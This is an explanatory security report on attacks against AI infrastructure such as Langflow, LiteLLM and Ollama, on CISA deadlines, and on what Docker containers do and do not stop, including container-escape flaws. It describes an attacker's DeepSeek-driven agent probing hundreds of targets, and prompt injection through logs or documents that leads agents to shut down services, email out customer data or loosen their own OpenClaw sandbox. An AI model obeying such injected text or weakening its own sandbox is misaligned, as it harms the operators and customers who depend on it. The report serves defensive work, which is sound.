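CISA also lists flaws in the general software that AI products run on, including a Linux kernel flaw that AI agents reportedly used to gain administrator rights inside an OpenAI environment, according to SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

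### How soon the attacks came

The Langflow team published its advisory for CVE-2026-33017 on 16 March 2026. Attackers were using the flaw within about 20 hours, according to researchers at the security companies Sysdig and Endor Labs cited in Particle.news' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline*. Nobody had published working attack code by then, so the attackers probably worked out how to exploit the flaw from the advisory and Langflow's public source code.

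Attackers took only a little longer to use the SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM. CERT.UG's *LiteLLM Pre-Authentication SQL Injection* (2026), an alert from Uganda's computer emergency team, puts the first confirmed attacks 36 hours after disclosure. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* was published on 8 May, the same day that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue. A company that relied on the NVD to learn of vulnerabilities therefore heard about this one only after attacks had begun.

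Other flaws reached the catalogue much later. Obsidian Security published the Langflow login-theft flaw on 5 December 2025, and CISA listed it on 21 May 2026, according to NVD. The Ray flaw had been public since 26 November 2025, according to INCIBE, and CISA listed it almost nine months later. CISA adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of attacks, so the listing date shows that attackers had tried the flaw by then, but not when they started.

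CISA added the MONAI Label bug to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities within ten days of the CVE's publication. The security-testing company Pentest-Tools gives the publication date as 20 November 2026 in its *monailabel* entry, and CISA issued its notice, reprinted in NewsBreak's *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog*, before the end of that month.

The 20-hour and 36-hour cases became news partly because they were so fast, and they are too few to give a typical figure. But they show that if an operator waits for a weekly maintenance slot to install a fix, attacks may begin first.

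### What the intruders took or installed

In the first wave of attacks on Langflow, in spring 2025, the intruders installed reverse shells and programs that mine cryptocurrency, a researcher at the security company Qualys told SC Media (*Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*). A reverse shell makes the victim's machine connect to the attacker and wait for commands. Attackers use it because many firewalls block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. Mining programs use the victim's processors and electricity to make money for the attacker, whatever the server is used for.

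A year later, the attackers using CVE-2026-33017 sought data more specific to AI software. Particle.news reports that they took .env files, which hold a program's settings, and .db files, which usually contain a database. On a Langflow server, both can hold the keys to connected services, and a thief can keep using those keys after the operator has repaired the server.

The most detailed figures concern another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0770. KEVIntel, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, runs decoy systems in many countries and first saw attempts against this flaw on 27 June 2026. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Windmill Flaw to Read Arbitrary Server Files Without Authentication* (2026) reports the numbers from KEVIntel's chief executive, Ryan Dewhurst. By the time of the article in July, the decoys had recorded 137 attempts, 75 of them in the previous seven days. The attempts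 came from 46 internet addresses in 17 countries.

Many of these attempts only tested whether the attack worked, by checking which user account the server was running under or reading a standard Linux file that lists the machine's accounts. Others looked for keys to Amazon's cloud service, copied the server's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), or downloaded further malware. The figures measure activity against KEVIntel's decoys, not how many real Langflow servers the same attackers broke into, and a single attacker can use many addresses.

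n8n attracted automated malware. CISA's additions to NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* link to a February 2026 report by the internet company Akamai on malware called Zerobot that targets n8n. CISA listed the flaw the following month.

By August, attackers were going after a wider range of AI servers. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises reports from Microsoft and Wiz. Microsoft described break-ins involving LiteLLM, Kestra and RAGFlow, a tool for answering questions from a company's documents. The intruders collected passwords and keys, opened reverse shells, mined cryptocurrency and set up ways to keep their access. Wiz ran decoy AI servers for 90 days and saw sustained attacks, including on LiteLLM and on MCP servers left open to the internet.

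Much less is known about the attacks on CVE-2026-42271, the LiteLLM flaw that let any key holder run commands. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) found no public details of them. Horizon3.ai showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw without a valid key by combining it with BadHost, a flaw in Starlette, the library that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests. In June nobody had confirmed that attackers were using the two together. CISA added BadHost to its catalogue on 2 September, which shows that attackers had tried it somewhere, but not necessarily against LiteLLM, because many other programs also use Starlette.

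LiteLLM's users also faced an attack that didn't exploit a bug in LiteLLM's code. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP got malicious versions of LiteLLM onto the Python Package Index, the site from which most Python users install software. Anyone who installed one of those versions ran the attackers' code, even if they had configured the server carefully. Installing the newest version quickly, which is the usual advice, doesn't help against this kind of attack and can do harm.

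### An attack on Langflow that failed

Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign in which an AI agent carried out some of the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker is a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai who uses the aliases knaithe and KnYuan. The attacker ran the Chinese language model DeepSeek inside a program called Hermes Agent and directed it to attack devices exposed to the internet. The attacker also used known flaws in Marimo and in general products such as Apache Tomcat and Citrix NetScaler in manual attacks. Together, the attacker and the agent tried to break into more than 460 targets, though the number of successful break-ins may be far smaller.

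The agent tried CVE-2026-33017 on a Langflow server and failed because the target had a restrictive configuration. The attack needs either a public flow or auto-login, and the server may have had neither. Limits on what the server's process could do, or on its network connections, might also have stopped it. The case is good evidence that an operator's settings can prevent the exploitation of a critical flaw, but it doesn't show that containers work better than simpler precautions.

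After the failure, the agent researched other vulnerabilities on its own, including some in n8n, to find another way in. Unit 42 also thinks the attacker let DeepSeek narrow down the list of targets, probably to save computing costs, and estimates that the system did in minutes targeting work that would take people hundreds of hours. When a failed attempt takes so little effort, closing one route may only send the attacker to the next exposed product. For example, securing a Langflow server would have done little to protect a company that neglected its n8n server.

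### Expel's 4.2%

In August 2026, Expel reported that it had examined more than 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 AI vendors and found what it calls exploitation evidence for 4.2% of them, or about 53.

Much of this evidence does not show that anyone has attacked a real user. Expel counts news of break-ins and KEV entries, but it also counts published attack code and high scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which forecasts how likely a bug is to be exploited. For CVE-2024-1728, a flaw in Gradio, a library for building web pages around AI models, the evidence is a public demonstration and a score of 85%. For CVE-2026-21852, the Claude Code flaw that could expose a user's key, it is a demonstration on GitHub. This evidence is still a reason to install the updates for both flaws.

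The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that, according to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of all vulnerabilities. The two figures don't show that attackers are three times as likely to use a flaw in AI software, because Expel's includes demonstrations and predictions, while VulnCheck's is meant to cover only flaws that attackers have used.

Expel's figures for individual products are also hard to interpret. Of the ten AI tools it gives totals for, nine have three CVEs with exploitation evidence, and the article describes three flaws for each of them. The column may therefore reflect how many examples Expel chose to present. The exception is Langflow, which has six, and the evidence for those is solid because CISA has listed the same six.

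These ten tools have 770 CVEs between them, and the table above includes nine KEV entries for them up to the end of August 2026: six for Langflow, two for LiteLLM and one for n8n. By this stricter count, about 1.2% of their flaws are known to have been exploited. The true share is probably higher, since the catalogue is incomplete. But Expel chose these ten because it considered them the ones under attack, so the share across all AI products could be lower. The available numbers are not enough to tell whether attackers favour AI software over other software.

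They do show that the attacks are very unevenly spread. Langflow has fewer CVEs than n8n in Expel's data (121 against 161) but more entries in the catalogue (six against one). A product's CVE count is a poor guide to how often attackers use its flaws.

### The three-day deadline

US federal agencies have to act on CISA's listings by a set date, and these deadlines have shortened. In May 2025, CISA gave agencies three weeks to deal with the first Langflow flaw, according to NVD. In spring 2026, it usually gave them two weeks, as it did for the Marimo flaw, according to NVD, but it gave them three days for the LiteLLM SQL injection flaw.

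CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026. It gives agencies three days to deal with a flaw if attackers are already using it, can automate the attack and can reach the affected machine from the internet (Dewhurst, *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them*, Help Net Security, 2026). In an August notice, CISA (2026) also stresses flaws that give an attacker total control of a machine. Agencies may put off lower-risk updates. The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, but CISA encourages everyone else to set priorities the same way.

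Under the rule, agencies had until 5 September to fix Kestra, part of the 2 September batch, on the systems that met the conditions. They had until 16 September to fix LiteLLM and Starlette, from the same batch. The difference may reflect how much control each flaw gives an attacker. Someone who can inject commands into Kestra's operating system can do almost anything there, while the LiteLLM flaw gives access only to the tools connected to the gateway. Agencies had two days to fix CVE-2026-9198, which allows full control of a default Langflow installation.

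Dewhurst calls three days "ambitious", because a large organisation may need that long to find out which machines run the software and who is responsible for them. He suggests using a virtual patch, a firewall rule that blocks the known form of the attack, until the update is installed. Such a rule can miss variations of the attack, so the update is still needed.

Even a three-day deadline can be too late, because it runs from the day CISA lists the bug. CISA listed CVE-2026-33017 nine days after the advisory came out, so an agency that met a three-day deadline would have acted on day 12. The attacks began on day one, weeks before the official fix.

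For this reason, another part of the directive may matter more for AI servers. It sets out when agencies must check whether someone broke in before they installed the update. An update fixes the bug, but it doesn't remove a reverse shell or cancel a stolen key. Help Net Security notes that operators who cannot update LiteLLM should replace the keys stored in it, and the same precaution makes sense for anyone who updated late.

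### What the catalogue misses

KEVIntel says it has confirmed more than a thousand exploited CVEs that CISA's catalogue does not include. The company has an interest in showing that the official list is incomplete, but its method is reasonable. It uses real applications or devices as decoys where possible. An AI model sorts the incoming attacks, and a researcher then checks whether the attack matches the CVE and whether it works in a laboratory. KEVIntel also accepts reports from vendors and other researchers when the evidence is good enough.

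CISA's rules explain part of the gap. An entry needs a clear remedy, so a product with no fix or workaround may stay off the list during the most dangerous period. Dewhurst adds that the list favours software that US federal agencies use, and that a large organisation like CISA can be slow. CISA may never notice a small company's chat page.

Evidence can also be slow to come out because vendors play down attacks. Dewhurst has seen vendors publish advisories that denied anyone had exploited a flaw but also listed traces left by a real break-in. Other vendors have claimed that an attacker needs a login when none was needed.

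Attacks can come to light outside CISA's catalogue. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported that VulnCheck had seen attackers using a flaw in Windmill, an open-source platform for developers' scripts and workflows, to read files from servers. The flaw was not among the four that CISA added to its catalogue at about that time. Windmill had released the fix in January and the advisory in March, but VulnCheck found about 170 systems in 24 countries that were still vulnerable.

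Other lists can make the evidence look stronger than it is. GCVE copies CISA's entries and labels both the first Langflow flaw and CVE-2026-33017 "successful exploitation", with 80% confidence, although CISA also counts failed attempts. The label is correct for these two flaws, because researchers saw the malware and the stolen files, but the public evidence for CVE-2026-42271 shows only that someone tried to exploit it.

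AI has made such attempts harder to judge. According to Dewhurst, people often give a language model the few published details of a flaw and ask it to write an attack. The result names the right product and the right part of the server but often doesn't work, and a single flaw can have dozens of these fakes. When someone runs one on the internet, KEVIntel's decoys record what looks like a new attack, and a researcher has to try to reproduce it to find out whether it works. Dewhurst therefore trusts reports of real break-ins most, then confirmed hits on decoys, and talk of new attack code least.

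## What does a Docker container stop, and what does it leave open?

Intruders on Langflow servers stole keys and mined cryptocurrency. Neither requires control of the host, so an attacker can do both from inside a Docker container. If an attacker uses a code-execution flaw to run commands in a container but does not escape it, the damage depends on Docker's default settings and on the keys, folders and connections that the operator gave the program.

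### What Docker blocks by default

An intruder inside the container sees the files from the container's image but not the host's home folders or backups, unless the operator has mounted them. The intruder also can't see or stop the host's other programs. Docker points out that the kernel code behind this separation has been in use on large numbers of servers since 2008.

Docker runs a container's commands as root unless the image or the operator names another user. Root inside a container is weaker than root on the host because Docker withholds most capabilities. An older list from Red Hat gives 14 that Docker still allows. With these, root can change a file's owner, ignore file permissions and send custom network packets. It can't load code into the kernel, change the host's clock or mount another disk.

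Docker says its default system-call filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls, and describes it as "moderately protective". Many of the blocked calls would fail anyway because the container lacks the capabilities they need. Other blocks close off parts of the kernel that have had dangerous bugs. Docker blocks io_uring, an interface for fast reading and writing, because attackers can use flaws in it to break out of containers. It also blocks the kernel's encryption interface because of CVE-2026-31431, which let programs in a container gain extra privileges.

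Docker's system call filter has to allow the calls that open files, start programs and connect to other machines, because a workflow builder needs them. An intruder needs only those calls to read a key and send it to another machine. The filter therefore protects the kernel, and so the host, but not the data in the container.

Operators can also switch these protections off. Docker's `--privileged` option grants every capability, removes the filter and gives the container access to the host's devices. Docker warns that such a container is not securely sandboxed and can take control of the host.

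### What the defaults leave open

A program needs its keys whether or not it runs in a container. Operators often pass them in as environment variables, which an intruder running as the same user can read. Docker warns that these variables may also appear in logs during debugging, and recommends its secrets feature instead.

A host folder mounted into a container is writable by default, according to Docker's *Bind mounts*, so an intruder can change or delete the host's files in it. File permissions offer little protection if the container runs as root. Docker warns that an attacker who takes over such a container has root access to everything the operator allocated to it.

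Changed files can also do harm later. If the folder holds a project's source code, the intruder can add commands to a build script that will run on the host when a developer next uses it. The intruder's code then runs outside the container without having broken any of its restrictions.

Containers on the same Docker network can connect to each other even on ports that the operator hasn't published. Docker compares them to physical machines plugged into one network switch. A workflow builder and its database often share a network, so an intruder in the builder can reach the database, and the password is usually in the builder's settings. The intruder can also reach every other container on that network, such as an inference engine that has no login because outsiders can't reach it.

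Docker allows containers to make outgoing connections by default, and these leave under the host's address, according to Docker's *Port publishing and mapping*. This can defeat the common precaution of restricting a company's main database to connections from the host's address, because the database will treat a connection from the intruder's container like any other from the host.

Docker also leaves the host's computing power unprotected by default. According to Docker's *Resource constraints*, a container has no limits on memory or processor time until the operator sets them. A cryptocurrency-mining program in the container can therefore use whatever the host can spare, including a GPU if the operator has given the container access to one.

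### Published ports and the host's firewall

Docker publishes a container's port on all of the host's network addresses unless the operator specifies a particular address. Docker calls this "insecure by default".

A firewall on the host may not block outside connections to a container. Many administrators of Debian and Ubuntu servers manage their firewall rules with a simple tool called ufw. If an administrator tells ufw to block port 8080 and publishes a container on that port, strangers may still be able to connect. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains that Docker's own rules redirect incoming traffic to the container before ufw's rules can apply to it.

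On systems with firewalld, another common firewall tool, Docker puts its networks in a zone that accepts traffic, and it lets any other zone forward traffic to that zone.

The simplest precaution is to publish the port only on the host's localhost address. Other machines then can't connect to it directly, although in Docker versions before 28.0.0, machines on the same local network segment still could. The operator can then put a web server with a login in front of the program.

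An operator who has to publish a port more widely can put filtering rules in DOCKER-USER, a chain Docker reserves for them. A cloud provider's firewall still works because it blocks traffic before it reaches the server. None of these measures stops a web page from attacking a local service through the user's browser, as in the Ray attack.

### One flaw in three installations

A small company might run a workflow builder on a Linux server, with a flaw in the builder that lets strangers run code. The builder holds keys for three model providers, uses one folder of project files and has a login to a customer database.

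If the builder runs directly on the host, it runs under the account of the employee who installed it. That employee's home folder also contains backup passwords and login keys for other servers. In the default container, the builder has the same keys in environment variables, and the project folder is mounted. The database runs in another container on the same network. The hardened container has every setting described below except the required login, so the intruder can still get in.

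| What the intruder could reach | Directly on the host | Default container | Hardened container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keys | All three | All three | One substitute key with a spending limit |
| Project folder | Read and change | Read and change | Read |
| Customer database | Everything the builder's login permits | Everything the builder's login permits | Only the tables the builder needs |
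| The employee's other files | Yes, including keys to other servers | No | No |
| Other programs on the server | See them, and stop the employee's | No | No |
| The company's internal network | Yes | Yes | Only the gateway and the database |
| Outgoing connections | Any address | Any address | Approved addresses, through a proxy |
| Computing power | All the server can spare | All the server can spare | Up to a set limit |
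| A lasting foothold | In the employee's account | In the container until someone deletes it, and in the project folder | Only in storage that has to stay writable |

The default container does a lot to protect the employee's files, which matters because the login keys in that home folder could have let the intruder into other servers. But it doesn't protect the provider keys or the database, which many attackers of AI servers want.

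The difference between the first two installations depends on how the company would otherwise have run the builder. Careful administrators give each server program its own account that can't open employees' private files, which would provide some of the container's benefit without Docker. The difference is often larger on a developer's laptop, because developers tend to run programs under the account that holds all their files and logins.

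### Adding the settings one at a time

**Running the builder as a non-root user** stops an intruder from altering programs that belong to root or opening project files that belong only to other accounts. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* describes this as the best way to prevent attacks that gain extra privileges from inside a container. The keys are still exposed, because the intruder's commands run as the same user as the builder.

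When software has to run as root, Docker can map the container's root user to a host user with no privileges. This feature is off by default, probably in part because the operator has to set the ownership of mounted folders beforehand.

A container's files are writable by default, according to Datadog's *The container's root filesystem should be set to read-only*. The `--read-only` option stops an intruder from replacing the builder's code or hiding a program among the container's files, so restarting the container removes most footholds.

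Docker's read-only option doesn't cover mounted folders, which need their own read-only setting. An operator who overlooks this will leave a mounted project folder open to changes. Some storage also has to stay writable. Langflow, for example, must save its users' flows, so an intruder could add commands to a saved flow and wait for someone to run it.

Docker recommends dropping every capability that a program doesn't need, and a workflow builder probably needs none of the 14 that Docker grants by default. In this example, the benefit is modest. Dropping them prevents an attacker with root in the builder's container from crafting network packets to impersonate the database on the shared network and intercept another program's traffic.

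A builder that runs as an ordinary user normally has no such capabilities, but it might gain them through a helper program that runs as root. Red Hat explains that a process can't gain a capability this way if Docker dropped it before the container started.

The container should also have limits on memory and processor time. These keep a cryptocurrency-mining program from taking resources the company's other services need, but they don't limit GPU use.

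With only these settings, the intruder can still read all three keys, copy the customer records and send them anywhere. The operator can prevent the sending by putting the builder on an internal Docker network with no route to the internet and letting it reach the model providers only through a proxy. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026), a proposal for securing agents on Kubernetes, recommends approving destinations by name because the IP addresses of outside services change.

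Such a filter stops ordinary reverse shells and most mining programs, which have to send their results to someone. It also keeps the intruder from exploring the company's internal network. However, even on an internal Docker network, a container can normally reach services on the host that listen on all addresses. Docker's stricter "isolated" mode removes the host's address from the network.

The filter is less reliable against data theft. An attacker who sends commands through the builder's web interface may be able to read the results in its replies, which the filter doesn't block because they aren't new outgoing connections. An attacker could also send stolen data to their own account with an approved model provider.

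Narrowly scoped keys limit what an intruder can do. The company can move the three provider keys to an AI gateway in another container and give the builder one substitute key with a spending limit, so a thief could run up charges only to that limit. The gateway then needs its own protection, as the LiteLLM flaws showed. A database login that can only read certain tables keeps the intruder from copying other tables or deleting anything.

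Docker's secrets feature gives a key only to the containers that the operator names, which makes the key less likely to end up in a log. But the builder must read the key to use it, so an intruder in the builder can read it too.

**Requiring a login** can prevent the break-in itself, but it doesn't block every Langflow flaw. The code checker before version 1.3.0 and the public flows both worked without a login, whatever the operator had configured. Expel says that turning off auto-login and requiring credentials closes the gaps behind CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0770 and CVE-2026-33017, which is too optimistic for at least two of them.

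A login is more dependable if a separate web server requires it before passing any request to the builder, because a missing check in the builder then matters less. But this also shuts out the anonymous visitors the company wanted to reach by making a flow public.

In this example, the container and its settings protect the host, the project files and the builder's own code. The network and credential rules provide almost all the protection for the keys, the database and the internal network. The company could apply most of those rules without Docker, but a container makes the network rules easier to write because it gives the builder its own network address, which a rule can single out. On a plain host, the builder shares its address with every other program.

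### When the image is less safe than the plain installation

An image also contains its developers' user and network address settings, which can be riskier than those in an ordinary installation, as was the case with the inference engine Ollama in CVE-2024-37032.

Ollama can download models from any server that a request names. Each model comes with a list of its parts, and Ollama used an entry from this list as part of a file name without checking it. Wiz's *Probllama* reports that an attacker could therefore set up a model server, tell someone else's Ollama to download from it, and write files outside the intended folder. Ollama had no built-in login, so the attacker only needed to connect to it.

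The way users had installed Ollama decided how serious this was:

| | Ordinary Linux installation | Official Docker image |
|---|---|---|
| Where Ollama listened | Localhost only | All addresses |
| User | Not stated by Wiz | Root |
| Consequence | Outsiders could not normally connect | Outsiders could connect through a published port, overwrite system files in the container and run code |

Wiz reported the flaw on 5 May 2024. Ollama's developers wrote a fix within about four hours and released it in version 0.1.34 three days later.

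The developers used the open address because localhost inside a container means the container itself, so a program that listens only there won't receive connections through a published port. The operator therefore has to limit access when publishing the port.

Wiz describes the Ollama server in Docker installations as publicly exposed, but it was exposed only if the operator also published the port without restricting it to localhost. Docker publishes ports on all addresses by default, so many operators could have done this without realising it. For them, moving Ollama into a container made a break-in more likely, although it also confined the attacker's code.

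The method Wiz demonstrated overwrote a system file, so running as a non-root user or with read-only files would have blocked it. Neither measure would necessarily have protected the server, because the researchers said they also had a way to attack servers that didn't run as root.

Wiz's scan in June 2024 found more than 1,000 Ollama servers open to the internet, some of them hosting private models. Wiz didn't say how many ran in Docker, so the scan can't show how much of the exposure came from the way Ollama was packaged. It is also too old to show how many servers are exposed now.

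Some of the underlying defaults remain, however. In August 2026, Expel still warned that Ollama has no login by default, and said that Flowise, a workflow builder, is open to anyone on the network unless the operator turns on authentication. Standard port numbers make such servers easy to find. Gradio normally uses port 7860 and OpenClaw port 18789, so a scanner can look for either by trying one port on each address.

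### When the image itself contains malware

Packaging can also protect users. In March 2026, malicious LiteLLM packages, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were available for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers who ran the official Docker image were not affected, because its build used fixed package versions and did not rely on the malicious packages.

Fixed version numbers, rather than the container's isolation, protected these users. People who built their own image at that time without specifying a version in the install command could have put the malware inside their container. Openwall (2026) reproduces the Python Package Index's advisory, which says the malware ran as soon as a program loaded any part of LiteLLM. It searched environment variables and files for login keys, passwords for code and image stores, and .env files. In a default container, the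 malware could not have found the login keys in an employee's home folder, but it could have read the provider keys in the environment variables and sent them out.

The attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated build system. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* explains that a compromised package in this system had access to secrets it should not have had, including ones used to publish releases. The company replaced its keys, separated parts of the build system and began signing its Docker images so that users could check where they came from.

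These changes did not prevent a worse incident seven months later. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0. LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "security"* (2026), a collection of the company's notices, reports that this version went to the company's image registries as well as the Python Package Index. This time, using the official image did not protect users. The malware stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the machine remotely.

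A signature shows that an image came from a particular release system, so it offers little protection once an attacker controls that system. LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days later. Earlier versions and the separate private release for business customers were safe.

Operators who had fixed their installation to an earlier image were therefore safe as long as they didn't update. The strictest way to fix an installation to one image is to specify a digest, a fingerprint of the image's exact contents. A tag such as "latest" is a name that developers can move to a new image. Docker's *Trust model for Compose files* recommends using digests in shared configuration files and reviewing the new content before changing a digest.

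But a fixed image keeps its old flaws too, so the operator still has to review and install security updates quickly.

### Why a container doesn't restrain a deceived agent

An attacker who deceives an agent may not need to run any code of their own. Narasimha describes agents that maintain a Kubernetes cluster and read log messages to find faults. An attacker who controls one program in the cluster can make it write instructions to the log, for example to shut down another service. If the agent follows them, it sends the shutdown command with its own valid credentials.

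Docker's controls determine which files, system calls and network connections a process can use. They don't check whether the agent's user wanted an action or a stranger's text prompted it, so they don't prevent an unwanted action that uses a connection the agent is supposed to have.

The same could happen in the hardened container if the workflow builder ran an agent that could read the customer database and send email. A document in the project folder could contain instructions to look up customers and email their details to an outsider. The non-root user, read-only files and dropped capabilities wouldn't stop the agent from following them, and neither would an outbound filter if the email service was on the approved list. The restricted database login would still limit the loss, because the agent could read only the tables that login covered.

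Lu and colleagues assume that an agent allowed to read a sensitive file and open outgoing connections will eventually send the file out, since nobody can predict what the agent will do. With fixed permissions, an operator can prevent this only by denying the agent either the file or the network. Their system, ClawLess, can instead allow outgoing connections until the agent reads a sensitive file, then block them. It can also let the agent use a password without seeing it. The agent can't copy the password into a message, but it can still use it for something the owner didn't want.

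Narasimha assumes that the attacker controls every choice the agent makes. In the proposed design, the agent can reach the cluster's control system only through a gateway, which checks the contents of each request as well as the type of action. The control system also applies its own rules, so an agent could change how many copies of a service are running but not reduce the number to zero. When the agent acts for someone, it gets no more access than that person has. A human has to approve any session that combines untrusted text, access to sensitive data and communication with the outside.

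The paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how many attacks these rules would stop or how often they would interfere with legitimate work. The rules also work better for some actions than for others. A rule against shutting down every copy of a service is easy to write, but it is much harder to write one that blocks an email to an attacker and still permits the emails the company wants its agent to send.

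## How do attackers get from a container to the host?

An intruder inside a container already has the keys and connections that the operator gave the program. Taking over the host also gives them everything in its other containers, its users' files and often logins to other machines. Attackers can reach the host through careless configuration, the add-on that gives containers access to a graphics processor, or bugs in the container software or the kernel. Some of these methods work for anyone who can run commands in a container, but others work only if the attacker made the image, so they are less dangerous to a company that runs only Langflow's official image.

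### Settings that hand over the host

A program that can use the Docker socket can escape its container without exploiting a bug, by having the Docker daemon start another container with the host's disk mounted. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* cites Docker's security team, which considers anyone with access to this interface to have root privileges on the host. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help because, as Wiz points out, Linux still lets programs send messages through it.

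A container in privileged mode doesn't even need the daemon's help, because it can mount the host's disks itself.

Operators sometimes have good reasons for these settings. For example, a dashboard that manages containers needs the socket. But no update can fix the problem, so the operator has to remove the setting or filter requests to the socket so that only a few harmless ones get through.

Software can also choose such settings without the operator noticing. OpenClaw, the open-source agent, can sandbox its tools in a Docker container. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw passed the sandbox's settings to Docker without checking them. Those settings could mount the Docker socket, connect the container directly to the host's network, or turn off the system-call filter and AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program may use.

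OpenClaw's developers assumed that only the operator would write these settings. But a malicious plugin or anyone who tampered with the settings file could also change them. In some cases the agent could too, so injected instructions might have led it to weaken its own sandbox.

The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. A new 208-line module checks requests to mount host folders in the sandbox before they reach Docker. It blocks the Docker socket, several system folders, and any folder that contains one of these, since mounting the parent would expose it too. Before the fix, the sandbox's isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults.

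A list of forbidden folders has the same weakness as Langflow's list of forbidden blocks. The folders that Suwansathit and colleagues name don't include ordinary users' home folders, where developers often keep login keys. OpenClaw could hardly forbid home folders altogether, because developers keep their projects there too.

Of the 470 OpenClaw advisories in the study, 39 concern the container boundary, including two rated critical and 14 rated high. One flaw let anyone who could reach the machine over the network see and control the sandbox's graphical screen without logging in.

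An attacker could also avoid the sandbox, because OpenClaw runs some commands directly on the host. By combining three flaws, they could make an agent connect to their server, then capture the agent's access token and use it to add commands to the approved list. The agent would then run those commands on the host, so a stronger container would not stop them.

### Why GPU support needs the host's privileges

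A container can't supply its own graphics driver, because part of the driver runs in the host's kernel. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit therefore adds the GPU's device files and the matching driver libraries to each container as it starts. An ordinary container isn't allowed to mount files from the host, so the toolkit mounts them from outside the container, with the host's privileges.

According to Wiz, Docker passes the new container to runc, the low-level program that creates it. After preparing the container's files, runc calls the toolkit, and only then does it finish applying the security restrictions and start the program inside. So for a short time, a privileged program on the host is working with files chosen by whoever made the image.

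In CVE-2024-0132, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit looked for certain NVIDIA libraries in the image and mounted them elsewhere in the container. It checked where each path led before mounting the library, but a malicious image could change where the path led between the two steps. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The toolkit could then mount the host's entire file system inside the container.

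That mount was read-only, but it included the Docker socket. Wiz's researchers used the socket to start a privileged container and took full control of the host.

Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 on 26 September. Trend Micro's researchers analysed the patch in October and found that it was incomplete. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced an update for the remaining flaw, CVE-2025-23359, on 11 February. Operators who had promptly installed the first fix therefore remained vulnerable for four and a half months.

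The second fix, version 1.17.4, is better designed. According to Trend Micro, an attacker can exploit the flaw in that version only if the operator has enabled an optional feature that takes libraries from the image. Most users therefore don't have to rely on the toolkit checking those paths correctly.

The next flaw was in one of the toolkit's hooks, which are programs that run at set points while a container starts. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the hook ran with root privileges on the host but inherited environment variables from the image. Some environment variables make Linux load extra code into a program, so a malicious image could load its own code into the hook and run it as root on the host, without relying on a race.

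Wiz reported this flaw, CVE-2025-23266 (severity score 9.0), at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a bulletin in July. Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw, and operators who couldn't update immediately could disable the hook.

The 2024 flaw didn't affect installations that used the Container Device Interface, a newer standard for giving containers access to hardware. In toolkit versions before 1.17.5, CVE-2025-23266 affected only those installations, so some operators who avoided the first flaw may have been exposed to the second.

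NVIDIA disclosed another race between check and use in July 2026.

| Flaw | Announced | Cause | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | A path could change between the check and the mount | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | The first fix left a similar race | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | A hook on the host inherited settings from the image | 1.17.8 |
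| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Another race between check and use | 1.19.1 |

The latest flaw could let an attacker run code and gain privileges, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* confirms that version 1.19.1 contains the fix. In November, however, *CVE-2026-24260* from OffSeq, a vulnerability tracker, still listed no fixed version and advised users to wait for one. OffSeq had found no reports of attacks.

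To use any of the three flaws from 2024 and 2025, an attacker has to get someone to run a malicious image with the toolkit, whether or not the machine faces the internet. An attacker who breaks into a running Langflow container normally can't use these flaws, because the toolkit has already finished its work.

Cloud services that let customers run their own images on shared GPUs are at much greater risk, since any customer may be the attacker. Wiz found several cloud providers where CVE-2024-0132 was exploitable. In some cases, exploiting it could have given an attacker control of a Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers.

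### Bugs in the container software

Docker and many other products rely on runc, so a bug in it affects much more than AI software. In November 2025, runc maintainer Sarai announced three flaws that could each lead to a full container escape (*runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, 2025).

Linux presents many kernel settings as files in a folder called /proc. Some affect the whole host. For example, one names a program that the host runs with full privileges, outside any container, whenever a process crashes. When runc starts a container, it has to keep the container from writing to these files.

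| Flaw | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | runc covers sensitive files with an empty device, but an attacker could replace the device with a link and make runc expose a sensitive file instead |
| CVE-2025-52565 | An attacker could use a similar link when runc set up the container's terminal |
| CVE-2025-52881 | An attacker could redirect runc's own writes to a different file in /proc |

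CVE-2025-52881 could also stop runc from applying AppArmor or SELinux, two Linux features that restrict programs. Docker's default AppArmor profile blocks attacks on CVE-2025-31133 unless the attacker also exploits CVE-2025-52881.

All three attacks need a container with specially chosen mounts. Sarai says operators who don't run images from unknown sources are not exposed. But the attack also works through a Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image, so a developer could be attacked by building a stranger's project. That matters for coding agents, which may build a project before anyone has read its files.

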